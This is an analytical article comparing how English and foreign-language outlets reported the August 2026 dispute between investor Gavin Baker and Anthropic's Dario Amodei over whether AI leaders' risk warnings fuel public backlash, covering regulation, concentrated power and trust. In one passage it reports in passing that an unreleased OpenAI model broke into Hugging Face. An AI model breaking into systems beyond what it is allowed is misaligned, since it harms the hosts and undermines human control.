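# How the media and commentators received the Amodei–Baker dispute over the AI backlash

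## What did Baker and Amodei say to each other?

In August 2026 the American investor Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in public about why so many Americans dislike artificial intelligence. Baker said Amodei's own warnings about the technology were helping to turn people against it. Amodei replied that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades, and that AI firms will win their trust only by doing real good, such as curing diseases. News outlets in several languages reported the exchange, and columnists, investors and rivals of Anthropic took sides. The main question was whether the people who build AI help or hurt public acceptance of it when they talk openly about its dangers.

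Neither man disputed that the backlash against AI is real. It shows in opinion polls and in local opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. In a Quinnipiac poll that Fortune (2026) cited, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

### The two men and their interests

Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, an American hedge fund. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), an article for the Chinese news portal Phoenix, describes him as an early investor in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. *Gavin Baker* (CEOInterviews.AI, 2026) summarises a June interview in which he discussed SpaceX's stock-market listing and named gigawatts of new computing capacity as one of the company's near-term drivers. An investor with that view has an obvious reason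 to mind when towns refuse data centres.

Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. In mid-August it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune newsletter *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the listing might come as soon as the autumn, that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Backers expected the listing to value it at $2 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*.

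The company's filing for the listing later gave a fuller picture of how much it depended on public goodwill. *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the filing showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, an operating loss of more than $8 billion, and at least $518 billion in long-term commitments for cloud services, computing power and infrastructure. It adds that the filing also warned investors of catastrophic or even existential risks from advanced AI. Because the company has promised to spend half a trillion dollars on computing, it needs data centres as badly as any investor does, so on that point, at least, Baker and Amodei wanted the same thing.

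### The "only private company" story

The exchange began when Baker appeared on the Friday 14 August episode of *All-In*, a business and technology podcast hosted by Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Sacks had been President Trump's "AI czar" and was already a critic of Anthropic. Baker said he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei had told others that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point", as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*.

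The Chinese transcript published by 瓦砾村夫 includes the rest of the conversation. Baker described a "maximalist" vision of a world with only Anthropic and governments. He thought the company was performing very well and surely had models more advanced than Fable, one of its released models. But he would probably not bet on the prediction, and he joked that Anthropic was still a long way from recovering rockets. Calacanis pointed out that somebody would still have to deliver lunch. Sacks found the remark hubristic and compared it to the arrogance of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Baker said he would advise Amodei never to repeat such a thing to anyone.

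Anthropic denied the story. Sasha de Marigny, its chief brand and communications officer, called it "complete and utter nonsense" on X. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called it "completely false" and said that whoever had told Baker was lying. Douglas also posted a passage from one of Amodei's essays under the heading "Economic concentration of power". In it, Amodei warns that when wealth is concentrated in very few hands, a few people can steer policy, everyone else loses economic leverage, and the democratic social contract may fail. Douglas argued that Anthropic worried about exactly this outcome and wanted competition.

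The story is weak evidence. Baker heard it secondhand and named nobody. Employees firmly denied it, but they cannot have heard everything Amodei has said in private. Kahn reports that Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim, and Amodei's two long posts indeed never mention it. (Kahn's summary also has Amodei saying that concentrated power is very different from a world with only one or a few companies, but the posts contain no such sentence.) Amodei's silence is not strong evidence either, because by the time he wrote, Baker had thanked Douglas for setting the record straight and moved on to other complaints. Nobody in the exchange clarified whether the alleged remark that one company could end up alone in the world was a boast or a warning, though Amodei's published essay is a warning.

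### Baker's post on X

Baker answered Douglas on Saturday 15 August, and it was this post that Amodei replied to. Baker wrote that the "larger issue" was that several very serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because "it is consistent with Dario's public messaging". He then argued that the essay Douglas had cited as evidence supported the opposite conclusion. The essay says that AI could endanger humanity and concentrate economic power to an extreme degree, and that it therefore needs careful regulation. To Baker, a man who says this in public sounds as if he expects to be among the few left holding the power. He added that he acknowledged the potential risks and believed Amodei raised them in good faith.

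Baker then argued that if AI is dangerous, society can either use regulation to concentrate it among a few chosen companies and politicians or distribute it widely. He preferred wide distribution. He cited the view of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not gone well historically. Baker said he wanted as many AI systems as possible to exist, to raise the odds that one of them would share his values.

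This part of the post uses two terms that recur throughout the dispute. Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established firms. Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by frightening the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download and run. People who fear capture tend to favour open-weight models because a company cannot easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

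Baker also thought Amodei had already lost the argument over regulation. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Baker said only an open-source model could deal with the attack. He expected this to end any chance of strict regulation in the near term. He added that nearly every big company except Anthropic had signed the letter from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The letter was probably "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an appeal to US policymakers that CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discusses.

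Baker then wrote, in the accusation that made the news, that Amodei's statements had failed to bring the rules Amodei wanted but had enormously helped the campaigns to ban data centres in the United States. This is the messaging claim, that AI leaders' warnings are a significant cause of the backlash. It requires that the warnings reach the public and make people think worse of AI, that those people then oppose data centres or at least stop defending them, and that enough data centres are lost to delay what AI could do. Baker thought AI could cure most diseases and bring a future of *Star Trek* abundance, and he concluded that Amodei was making that future less likely. Kahn adds that Baker also feared for American leadership in the technology.

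Baker's post contains very little evidence for any of these links. He cited no poll and no local campaign that had used Amodei's words. Instead, he predicted that anti-data-centre groups would run advertisements with clips of Amodei describing how dangerous AI might be. That is easy to imagine, but the charge was that the damage had already happened.

Baker therefore respectfully suggested that Amodei try to be a more positive advocate for his own industry, since he was about to lead one of the most important listed companies in the world and the push for regulation had failed, at least for now. *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also relates this suggestion. Baker reasoned that if strict rules later proved necessary, Amodei would argue for them more effectively if he had been open to the alternative. As an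 investor, Baker also wrote that a few months earlier the main risk he had seen to Anthropic was that the government would nationalise it, and he blamed that risk on Amodei's own words and conduct.

### Amodei on regulation and concentrated power

Amodei replied the same day in two posts, remarking that he does not usually spend much time on social media. 瓦砾村夫, whose article appeared on Sunday morning in China, put the posts about two hours earlier, when it was still Saturday, 15 August, in the United States. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) gives the same date.

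Amodei's first post is about regulation, and he opens it by calling Baker's two options "a false choice". He described a Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with regulatory capture, and regulatory capture with concentration of power. He noted that many people outside that bubble think regulation restrains companies and protects ordinary people. He did not fully accept their view either, because so much depends on the content of each rule. But he thought his critics underrate how far fair institutions can spread power out. He drew what he called a crude analogy to the court system, which he said can feel stuffy and elitist but still defends vulnerable people far better than mob justice does.

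He then answered the charge of capture with examples. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier labs and leave smaller competitors better off. It supported SB 53, a California law that imposes transparency requirements on large AI companies and exempts any firm below a $500 million threshold. It was ambivalent about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and objected to its lower threshold. The testing process it has urged on the White House and on CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would be stricter for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. He also cited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on slowing the development of the best models. He said this would give others time to catch up, at least if it were carried out the way Anthropic would prefer.

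The post's main claim is that AI concentrates power by its nature, whatever governments do. He pointed to the scaling laws, the finding that models improve as developers put more resources into building them. If that holds, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the most computing power. In his view, open-weight models help only somewhat, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run on. They shift power towards those who own the most chips, who are "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". He argued that the right "rules of the road" could deal with AI's dangers, restrain the frontier labs and still leave room for open-weight models.

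Amodei also denied that he had lost. The Trump administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release, and open-weight models as they neared the frontier. He strongly supported both plans, subject to the details. He also backed an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Cognitive Revolution describes Hassabis's version as having a mostly independent board and real power to withdraw a model's certification. Amodei recalled that six months earlier, most of the industry had been pushing to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal plan to replace it.

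He was wise to be cautious about the details. Benzinga noted that the White House had reportedly told the big AI companies earlier that month that its planned safety tests would exempt open-weight models. If so, the government's plan differed somewhat from what Amodei was praising. Sacks dismissed any such regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers.

### Amodei on why people dislike AI

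The second post, about the backlash, makes four claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Amodei first defended his own record, writing, "I do not agree that my messaging has been disproportionately negative." He had published one major essay on the risks and one on the benefits, and in interviews he made a point of mentioning both. He blamed any gloomier impression on the short clips that circulate on social media, which lean negative because negativity gets clicks. He had written the essay on benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, because he felt the industry had not painted an inspiring enough picture. Much of it argues that AI could help cure most human diseases in roughly five to ten years. He gave a personal reason for his urgency: his father died of hepatitis C a few years before a drug arrived that cures 95% of patients.

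The essays support Amodei's account. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), his essay on AI's risks, presents itself as the companion to his hopeful one and warns against "doomerism", which it defines as thinking about those risks in a quasi-religious way. But an even count of essays shows only what he has written, and Baker was complaining about what people hear. If the clips that reach most people are the frightening ones, as Amodei himself says, the public can still get an unbalanced picture from him. His prediction that AI could wipe out white-collar jobs on a large scale reached far more people than any of his essays, though Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that he has since toned it down.

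In the text that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog, Amodei accepted that AI is unpopular and thought this a serious problem. But he did not think the dislike was "primarily caused by me or any other AI leader warning about AI's risks". He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Ordinary people, he wrote, distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the causes went back decades and that AI was only the latest instance.

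Amodei said that warnings were not "primarily" the cause of negative perceptions of AI, so he and Baker could both be right. If warnings account for a fifth of the dislike and old distrust for the rest, Amodei's sentence is true, but so is Baker's complaint, because a fifth of the country's hostility could easily decide a close vote on a data centre. The two men contradict each other only if Baker meant that warnings are the main cause or Amodei meant that they have no effect, and neither said so. Ten days later, Fortune left out "primarily" when it told readers that Amodei had said the negative perceptions were not due to such comments. Amodei did not answer the most concrete part of Baker's charge, as neither of his posts mentions data centres.

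Amodei argued that AI companies would win trust through real achievements, not marketing. Some people had urged Anthropic to run what he called "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". He thought it would fail because the promise that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he said. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, and this was "totally on us". He said Anthropic was rapidly expanding its work in biology and medicine and hoped for "early glimmers" within months and remarkable results within a few years.

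This does not follow from the trust diagnosis, although he treated the two as one argument. People who suspect a new trick behind everything the tech industry does might well suspect one behind a cancer drug, starting with its price. Amodei said he did not want to make empty promises, but the talk of early glimmers was itself a promise, from a company about to sell shares. The Next Web noted that investors were pricing the listing on those results.

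Amodei wrote that he has to speak honestly about the risks until the results arrive. He argued that honesty is "the right thing on the merits" and that, as a way of earning people's trust, it is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" keeping quiet about the risks or steering attention away from them. He reasoned that people already sense that the risks are real. If so, a chief executive who denies the risks sounds like a liar, while admitting them tells people little that is new.

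The factual half of Amodei's honesty claim is only about trust in the speaker, which is different from liking the product. A frank warning could make people think better of Amodei and worse of AI. The comparison he chose also flatters him a little, since Baker had asked him to talk more about the benefits, not to ignore the risks. In making the honesty claim, Amodei did not compare candour with talking more about the benefits.

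### Baker's reply

Baker replied warmly about twenty minutes later. According to 瓦砾村夫, he praised Amodei for engaging so constructively and said that open conversation is a good way to build trust with the public. He agreed that the best thing the industry could do was actually cure cancer. He did not address the trust diagnosis or withdraw what he had said about data centres. He wrote that he had always thought the essays were great, but that, given human psychology, an even balance of risk and opportunity might still lean too far towards risk. He added that reasonable people could disagree about that.

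## What did English-language news reports put first?

TechCrunch, an American technology news site, reported the exchange on Sunday 16 August, the day after Amodei's posts. Ma's report for Fortune appeared at 5:30 p.m. New York time that day. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), a three-paragraph newsletter item, followed about an hour later, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) about an hour after that. The Next Web and the financial news site Benzinga published reports within days.

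Fortune, Semafor, PYMNTS, The Next Web and Benzinga took all their Amodei quotations from his posts on X. They were summarising the same text, so their stories differ mostly because each outlet chose different parts of it.

All five reports left out how friendly the exchange was. Amodei began by thanking Baker for "an especially thoughtful exchange", and Baker's answer was just as polite. Fortune, Semafor and Benzinga correctly wrote that Amodei "pushed back", but that phrase doesn't convey that the two men ended up agreeing about the value of actually curing cancer.

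The five outlets reported Amodei's defence but left out Baker's reply, which he had posted on Saturday, before any of them published. Their readers also missed Baker's best point, that an even balance of risks and benefits might still leave people too worried.

### A defence or a confession

PYMNTS, a site that covers payments and business technology, and The Next Web ran very different headlines about the same post. PYMNTS chose "Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist", and The Next Web chose "Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises". From the headline alone, a PYMNTS reader would think Amodei had defended himself, while a Next Web reader would think he had confessed.

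The Next Web and PYMNTS both quoted Amodei's denial that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative" and mentioned his hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. But The Next Web opened with his statement that AI companies have not yet kept their big promises, which PYMNTS left out, along with everything he wrote about curing cancer. PYMNTS reported why Amodei thinks people distrust the industry but not what he proposes to do about it.

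Each headline also stretches what Amodei wrote. PYMNTS's headline is about what he believes, but he was defending what he says in public, which he called "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". The hopeful essay would have gone a long way towards settling a dispute over whether Amodei was secretly a pessimist, but Baker had called the essays great and accepted that Amodei raised the risks in good faith. Baker's complaint was close to saying that an optimist can still frighten people.

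The Next Web overstated Amodei's concession when it wrote that he "has conceded the case against his own industry". He conceded one criticism. In the full sentence, which Ma quotes, he called it "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies, ranking it above the others, including Baker's. The Next Web's quotation starts at "The most accurate criticism" without marking the omission, though the missing words matter little by themselves. The article reports that Amodei rejects the blame for the backlash, but it never names Baker, so its readers could not tell that he was answering a particular critic.

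Still, "admits" is a fair word for what The Next Web was describing, because Amodei said that his company had not yet delivered and that this was "totally on us".

Fortune also used "admits", with less reason. Ma's headline begins "Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust". People admit things that count against them, but the crisis of trust was Amodei's defence. If old distrust of companies and governments explains why people dislike AI, then his warnings are not the main reason. TechCrunch had Anthropic's chief executive *saying* that the AI backlash is fundamentally a crisis of trust, according to the link to its report in PYMNTS's article. Unlike "says", which presents a claim that readers can accept or doubt, "admits" makes it sound as if Baker had forced it out of him.

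Ma did much the same later, in the passage on regulation. He wrote that Amodei "conceded" that AI tends by its structure to concentrate power, presenting this as a point in Baker's favour. Amodei had volunteered it as the central point of his first post, and as an argument against Baker's position.

Fortune's headline also leaves the tech industry out of Amodei's list of what people distrust. He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments "or the tech industry" and suspect that "we" are cooking up something. Ma quotes the sentence correctly in the body of the article, but a reader who stopped at the headline would miss that Amodei had included his own industry.

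Semafor's headline, "Amodei addresses AI backlash", is neutral. In two sentences under it, Semafor reported that Amodei pushed back against the criticism of his messaging, then acknowledged that AI firms have not yet delivered. It left out his diagnosis about trust, which connects the two points, so readers learn that he rejects the blame but not what he blames instead. Semafor also wrote that he thinks curing cancer is the most effective way "to counter criticism", but Amodei was writing about how to win back trust, which is a larger aim than answering critics.

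### A dispute over regulation

Only Benzinga built its story around regulation and competition. Its first sentence gives Amodei's argument that carefully designed rules can limit the power of frontier labs without harming competition or open-weight models. The article then covers the podcast, Douglas's denial, Baker's post and Amodei's answer, in that order. It is the only one of the five reports that explains how the exchange began.

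Its headline, though, is the most misleading. Benzinga asks whether Anthropic will be "the Only Private Company in the World?", says that Amodei is pushing back, and ends with a truncated quotation, "I Do Not Agree That…". The missing words are "my messaging has been disproportionately negative", but readers would probably think Amodei had denied the rumour about the only private company. He never addressed that rumour in his posts, and the denial that the article reports came from Douglas.

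The other four outlets left out the rumour, which is defensible because it was secondhand and Anthropic's staff had denied it. But without it, readers had little way of knowing why Amodei was suddenly writing at such length about concentrated power. Ma gives that subject several paragraphs but never mentions what prompted Amodei to write about it.

Benzinga also left out Amodei's main argument about power, that the scaling laws favour whoever can afford the most computing. Ma included it, but presented it as a concession. None of the five named SB 53, the California law that Amodei had offered as evidence of his good faith. Fortune and Benzinga both reported his claim that rules can favour smaller competitors, but neither gave an example that readers could look up.

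### How much of the argument readers could judge

The outlets differed widely in how much of the exchange they passed on.

| Outlet | Names Baker | Trust diagnosis | Undelivered promises | Honesty claim | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Semafor | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ma | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Next Web | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
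| Benzinga | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Three of the five reports never named Baker. Semafor clearly stated his accusation that Amodei's messaging "has stoked the growing backlash", but didn't say who made it. Ma called it a "notion". Baker is an investor with a stake in new computing capacity, and readers can't discount the accusation for that interest if they don't know it came from him.

PYMNTS named Baker and quoted his suggestion that Amodei become "a more positive advocate for his own industry" and his view that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation. These quotes show what Baker wanted, but not why he thought the warnings had done harm.

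Benzinga gave Baker the most space by far. It reported his fear of concentrated power, his appeal to Zuckerberg, his wish to hear more about medicine and his openness to regulation if it proved necessary. It left out his remark that he would probably not bet on the "only private company" prediction, which 瓦砾村夫 included for Chinese readers. Of the five reports, only Benzinga's mentioned data centres, his only specific example of damage.

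Benzinga changed Baker's accusation. Baker had written that Amodei's statements about AI had already been an enormous help to the campaigns against data centres. Benzinga wrote that Amodei's push for stricter regulation "could instead fuel opposition to data centers", which made the effect a future possibility and attributed it to lobbying rather than frightening talk. One could test Baker's claim by looking for local campaigners who had used Amodei's words, but would have to wait to test Benzinga's.

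So readers of these reports could not have judged the messaging claim properly. The reports also did not mention that Baker offered almost no evidence for it. Four of them repeated the accusation, or Amodei's denial of it, but left out the part about data centres, where the lack of evidence is easiest to see. Kahn gave Baker's side more space in his Fortune newsletter two days after Ma's report, but that was commentary.

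News reports gave even less prominence to the honesty claim. Amodei had directly answered the question of whether an industry loses public trust by talking openly about danger, but only Ma quoted his answer, in the last paragraph of his article.

### Facts the outlets added

Ma added the fact that bears most directly on the dispute. He reminded readers that Amodei had famously predicted that AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs, and reported that he had more recently called AI a multiplier of output, not a destroyer of jobs. He noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had changed his message in a similar way, and that both companies were heading for stock-market listings. (Ma overstated the original forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives it as half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs.)

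The softened forecast is awkward for Amodei. He may have softened it because it was alarming people, in which case he was already taking something like Baker's advice while denying that he needed it. He may have done it to please investors, which would make him less candid than he claimed to be. Or he may have changed his mind about the economics, which would be to his credit. Ma mentioned the change alongside the coming listings and left readers to draw their own conclusion, but the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

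Ma's Fortune article also introduced an error that flatters Anthropic. He wrote that there "are" early glimmers of what could be incredible results, but Amodei had written only that he hoped for "some early glimmers in the coming months", as The Next Web quoted him. The difference matters because Anthropic is about to sell shares partly on the promise of such results.

The Next Web cited a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. It wrote that the survey "supports" Amodei's premise. But that premise, that the public has a negative view of AI, was one Baker shared, and the survey does not show whether warnings or long-standing distrust produced that view. The Next Web did say that Amodei's explanation was "harder to test", and it was the only one of the five outlets to print other people's objections to his argument.

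Semafor and Benzinga also included figures for Anthropic's revenue. Semafor cited Bloomberg for second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, a 14-fold rise, which 瓦砾村夫 explains is measured against the same quarter a year earlier. Semafor also cited Reuters for a target of up to $200 billion a year by 2028. Benzinga gave a similar target for 2028 but used an older second-quarter forecast of at least $10.9 billion. It disclosed that it had produced the article partly with AI tools. Neither outlet explained how the figures related to the backlash, although Semafor mentioned that Anthropic was trying to attract investors.

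### Who relied on whom

Of the five outlets, only PYMNTS openly based its account on another's, crediting TechCrunch and linking to its report and to Amodei's post. The advice that Amodei should be a more positive advocate also appears in the Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, so TechCrunch probably chose that part of Baker's post and the other two followed. The Next Web credited TechCrunch for its photograph of Amodei, but that credit doesn't show where the article's text came from.

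PYMNTS wrote that Baker, both on X and on the *All-In* podcast, had blamed Amodei's warnings for the backlash. But the podcast remark that started the dispute was about Anthropic's ambitions, and Baker made the accusation about the backlash in his post the next day. Combining the two made the exchange look simpler than it was.

The outlets could have made the same mistake without copying one another, however. Amodei had written that the public's negative view of AI was not "primarily" caused by warnings from him or other AI leaders. None of the five kept that word. PYMNTS wrote that he disagreed that the negativity "resulted from" the warnings, and The Next Web wrote that he "does not accept that his own warnings caused it". Ma wrote that he blamed neither himself nor any other AI executive. Without "primarily", two positions that could both be true look like opposites. Willison kept the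 word when he copied the passage to his blog that same Sunday.

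## What changed when the story was retold in other languages?

Most of the translated reports kept the qualification "primarily", which all five English reports had dropped. Сизов, writing for the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA on 18 August, used a phrase that means "first and foremost". Begeek's *Anthropic face à la défiance croissante envers l’IA* (2026), published in France the same day, has "surtout" (mainly). Two Chinese financial outlets kept the qualification on 17 August, in 中财网's *Anthropic CEO称AI backlash根源是信任危机* (2026) and Zhitongcaijing's *Anthropic CEO Rejects “Pessimistic Remarks Trigger AI Backlash* (2026). The standfirst of *Anthropic CEO’su Dario Amodei* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Webrazzi, attributes the dislike to deep distrust of the technology sector *more than* to leaders' warnings. Readers of these reports could see that Amodei had allowed that Baker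 might be partly right.

The most likely reason is that several of these outlets worked from TechCrunch, which evidently quoted the word. Сизов and Zhitongcaijing both remark that "trust" keeps appearing in headlines about Sam Altman, a comment not found in Amodei's posts. The Ukrainian, French and two Chinese reports also mention data centres, which four of the five English reports left out, and all of them cover the argument about regulation.

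### Mistakes and softenings

Сизов follows TechCrunch so closely that the Ukrainian text includes the note that the post had been updated. It names Baker and places the backlash in the United States. Its one significant slip is in the sentence about what would change people's minds, where Amodei's "actually curing cancer" becomes "фактичне лікування раку", the actual *treatment* of cancer. Doctors have long treated cancer, so this is a much easier test to pass. The same sentence uses the right verb for the promise that AI will cure cancer, so most readers would probably work out what Amodei meant.

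The errors in Zhitongcaijing are worse, at least in the English version on the Canadian site of the trading app Webull, which reads like machine translation. Baker becomes "Gavin Beck", probably because Chinese usually writes the two surnames with the same characters. TechCrunch's own observation that other people share Baker's view is attributed to Beck. The most damaging mistake is in the last sentence, where Amodei wants rules that restrain "cutting-edge AI companies" while "reserving development space for them". He actually wanted to leave that space for open-weight models, not the frontier labs. Readers who already suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture would take the mistranslation as an admission. The Chinese original may well have got this sentence right.

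中财网 published six short paragraphs at 1:36 a.m. on Monday in China (early Sunday afternoon in New York), about four hours before Ma's report for Fortune. The article doesn't name Baker. It says Amodei was responding to criticism from "投资者", a word that can mean one investor or many. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's own investors had complained, which would be a much bigger story for a company about to sell shares.

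中财网 also softened Amodei's "totally on us". Amodei was accepting blame, but the Chinese item presents the failure to deliver on big promises as the core problem that the industry should now work hardest to solve. It also omits the cancer remark.

Jordan Servan's French article for Begeek openly sides with Amodei and is one of the fuller accounts. It names Baker, explains his complaint about data centres and sets out why Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI and distributing it. It also reports that Amodei accepts responsibility for the unkept promises. But it too leaves out medicine and biology, so readers don't learn how Amodei hopes to keep those promises.

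### Curing cancer without Baker

Other outlets did the reverse: they built the story around cancer and left out Baker and regulation. The technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) based *Anthropic CEO称AI信任要靠“治愈癌症” 马斯克点评* (2026) on a Business Insider report and published it on 17 August. The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva ran a short item the same day, *Глава Anthropic объяснил кризис доверия к искусственному интеллекту* (2026), as did RT en Español, the Spanish service of the Russian broadcaster RT, with *Así podría la IA recuperar la confianza del público* (2026).

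Outlets differed in how strongly they worded Amodei's remark that the thing that will work is "actually curing cancer". In the headline of *Face au scepticisme croissant envers l'IA*, the French programmers' site Developpez has him calling it the *only* way for AI to win the public's trust. In 凤凰网科技, delivering on the promises is the *best* way to win over sceptics. RT en Español opens with the weakest version, that curing cancer *could* be *one of* the ways to regain credibility, but later quotes him making a firmer claim.

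These differences affect how easy Amodei is to refute. Any trust that AI companies gain by other means counts against the claim that a cure is the only way to earn it, but almost nothing counts against the claim that a cure is one possible way among several. His own wording is closer to the French headline than to RT's opening, but he was comparing a cure with a marketing campaign and didn't discuss other ways of earning trust. *Face au scepticisme croissant envers l'IA* adds some in its summary, which reports critics' reply that the industry will also need more transparency, better access and more accountability.

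凤凰网科技 was less careful than the TechCrunch group about the cause of the backlash. It reported that Amodei believes his warnings are simply not the reason people distrust AI. It also described the promises he wants to keep as "天花乱坠", an idiom for extravagant and unrealistic talk, where Amodei had written only of "big promises". Its headline advertised a comment by Elon Musk, who in effect called the posts an interesting exchange, but the article never mentions that Amodei was exchanging views with anyone. It usefully added that Musk and Anthropic had grown closer and had signed a deal to lease data-centre capacity.

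Govorit Moskva kept more of the diagnosis about trust in less space. Its few sentences cover the decades-old suspicion of governments and technology companies, the cancer cliché and the hope of early results within months. It also kept the full admission of fault, "полностью наша вина" ("entirely our fault"). It left out Baker's accusation and Amodei's denial, so nothing in the item suggests that anybody had blamed the warnings.

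RT en Español begins with Amodei's view that grand promises won't restore trust and ends, under a separate subheading, with his own forecast of cures for most diseases. In his post, Amodei mentioned the forecast to show that he does talk about benefits. RT left this out, so the forecast reads like a new announcement.

Two later articles contrasted the cancer line with Anthropic's finances. In *治好癌症，大家就会相信AI？*, published on the Chinese portal NetEase on 18 August, 辰辰 (2026) asked in the headline whether people would really trust AI once it had cured cancer, and answered that critics were mocking Amodei for thinking it was that simple. The article opens by contrasting the undelivered promises with Anthropic's revenue and expected $2 trillion valuation.

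On 12 November, the South Korean reporter 박 (2026) recalled the August post in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*, an article for the news site iNews24. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released a video for investors in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past within ten years. 박 followed this prediction with Amodei's August remark that most people find such talk deceptive. The article draws no conclusion, but the contrast is awkward for Amodei, who had said in August that he didn't want to make empty promises. In Amodei's defence, the article also reports that Anthropic had by then opened a laboratory in San Francisco and begun searching for drugs itself.

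### Additions in Chinese

瓦砾村夫's report, the fullest in any language, appeared before TechCrunch's. It includes translations of both of Amodei's posts, Baker's long post and Baker's reply. Of the non-English reports covered here, it is the only one known to include Amodei's honesty claim.

The article's headline is unfair to Amodei, though. It has "Dario" saying that Anthropic may become the only company in the world, but the article itself explains at length that this was Baker's secondhand story. The headline also drops the word "private", which makes the supposed boast sound even stranger.

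瓦砾村夫 added a criticism from Musk that bears directly on the messaging claim. In a July interview with *The Economist*, Musk called Amodei highly principled but thought he had dug a hole for himself over Mythos, an Anthropic model. Amodei had described Mythos as very frightening and then said the company would release it. Musk thought this would obviously alarm people. His complaint is narrower than Baker's, because it concerns warning people about a product while selling it to them. It is also harder for Amodei to answer by counting essays, because a chief executive could balance risks and benefits perfectly and still leave people wondering why he was selling something dangerous.

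The Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA left Baker out of its report of 17 August, *Anthropic執行長直指AI信任危機 非溝通問題* (2026), which it describes as a compilation of foreign news reports. The report attributes to Amodei a list of four dangers, a call for compulsory outside testing of large models and a comparison with aviation safety rules, none of which appears in either post. It also covers watermarks and copyright lawsuits.

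One of these additions changes Amodei's explanation of why the public distrusts AI. In SUN MEDIA's version, he thinks people's doubts are rational because they have felt the harms and risks of AI before seeing its benefits. His posts instead blame a distrust much older than AI, which would have made people suspicious of AI however it arrived. If the harms of AI were the cause, companies could reduce the hostility by reducing those harms, for example by protecting jobs. A Taiwanese reader would come away believing that SUN MEDIA's explanation was Amodei's.

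### "Screw them over"

In the English text that Willison copied, people suspect that "we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". "Screw over" is a rude phrase for treating someone unfairly and leaving them worse off, usually by cheating. Few of the translations kept both the trickery and the harm.

Govorit Moskva used the verb "обмануть" (to deceive), and Сизов used the Ukrainian "обдурити" (to fool). Both verbs convey the deception but lose most of the sense of injury. The Russian item then uses a related noun, "обман" (deception), to describe how people see the promise to cure cancer, so the whole complaint seems to be about lying. That makes honesty look like a better remedy than it does in English. A company that is frank about its risks might reassure people who fear being lied to, but it might not reassure people who fear being screwed over, since it can tell them the truth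 about their jobs and still take them.

Begeek came closest to the tone with "les avoir" (literally "to have them" or "to get them"), which means to trick them. The phrase is informal, like the original, but milder.

The two Chinese versions differ more from each other than the French does from the English. 瓦砾村夫 used "坑害", to harm someone by trickery, which keeps both the harm and the cheating. 中财网 wrote "损害公众利益", to damage the public interest, which sounds like an official statement and omits both the cheating and the person being cheated. It also suggests the kind of problem that people expect a regulator to handle, whereas Amodei was describing people who distrust governments as well.

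Сизов and 瓦砾村夫 kept Amodei's "we", but Govorit Moskva, Begeek and 中财网 replaced it with the institutions, which makes Amodei sound like an outside observer diagnosing other people's bad reputation.

### An American backlash or a universal one

Amodei's sentence about "ordinary people" doesn't mention a country. Baker tied the argument to the United States through the campaigns against American data centres. Outlets that left Baker out usually left out the American setting too.

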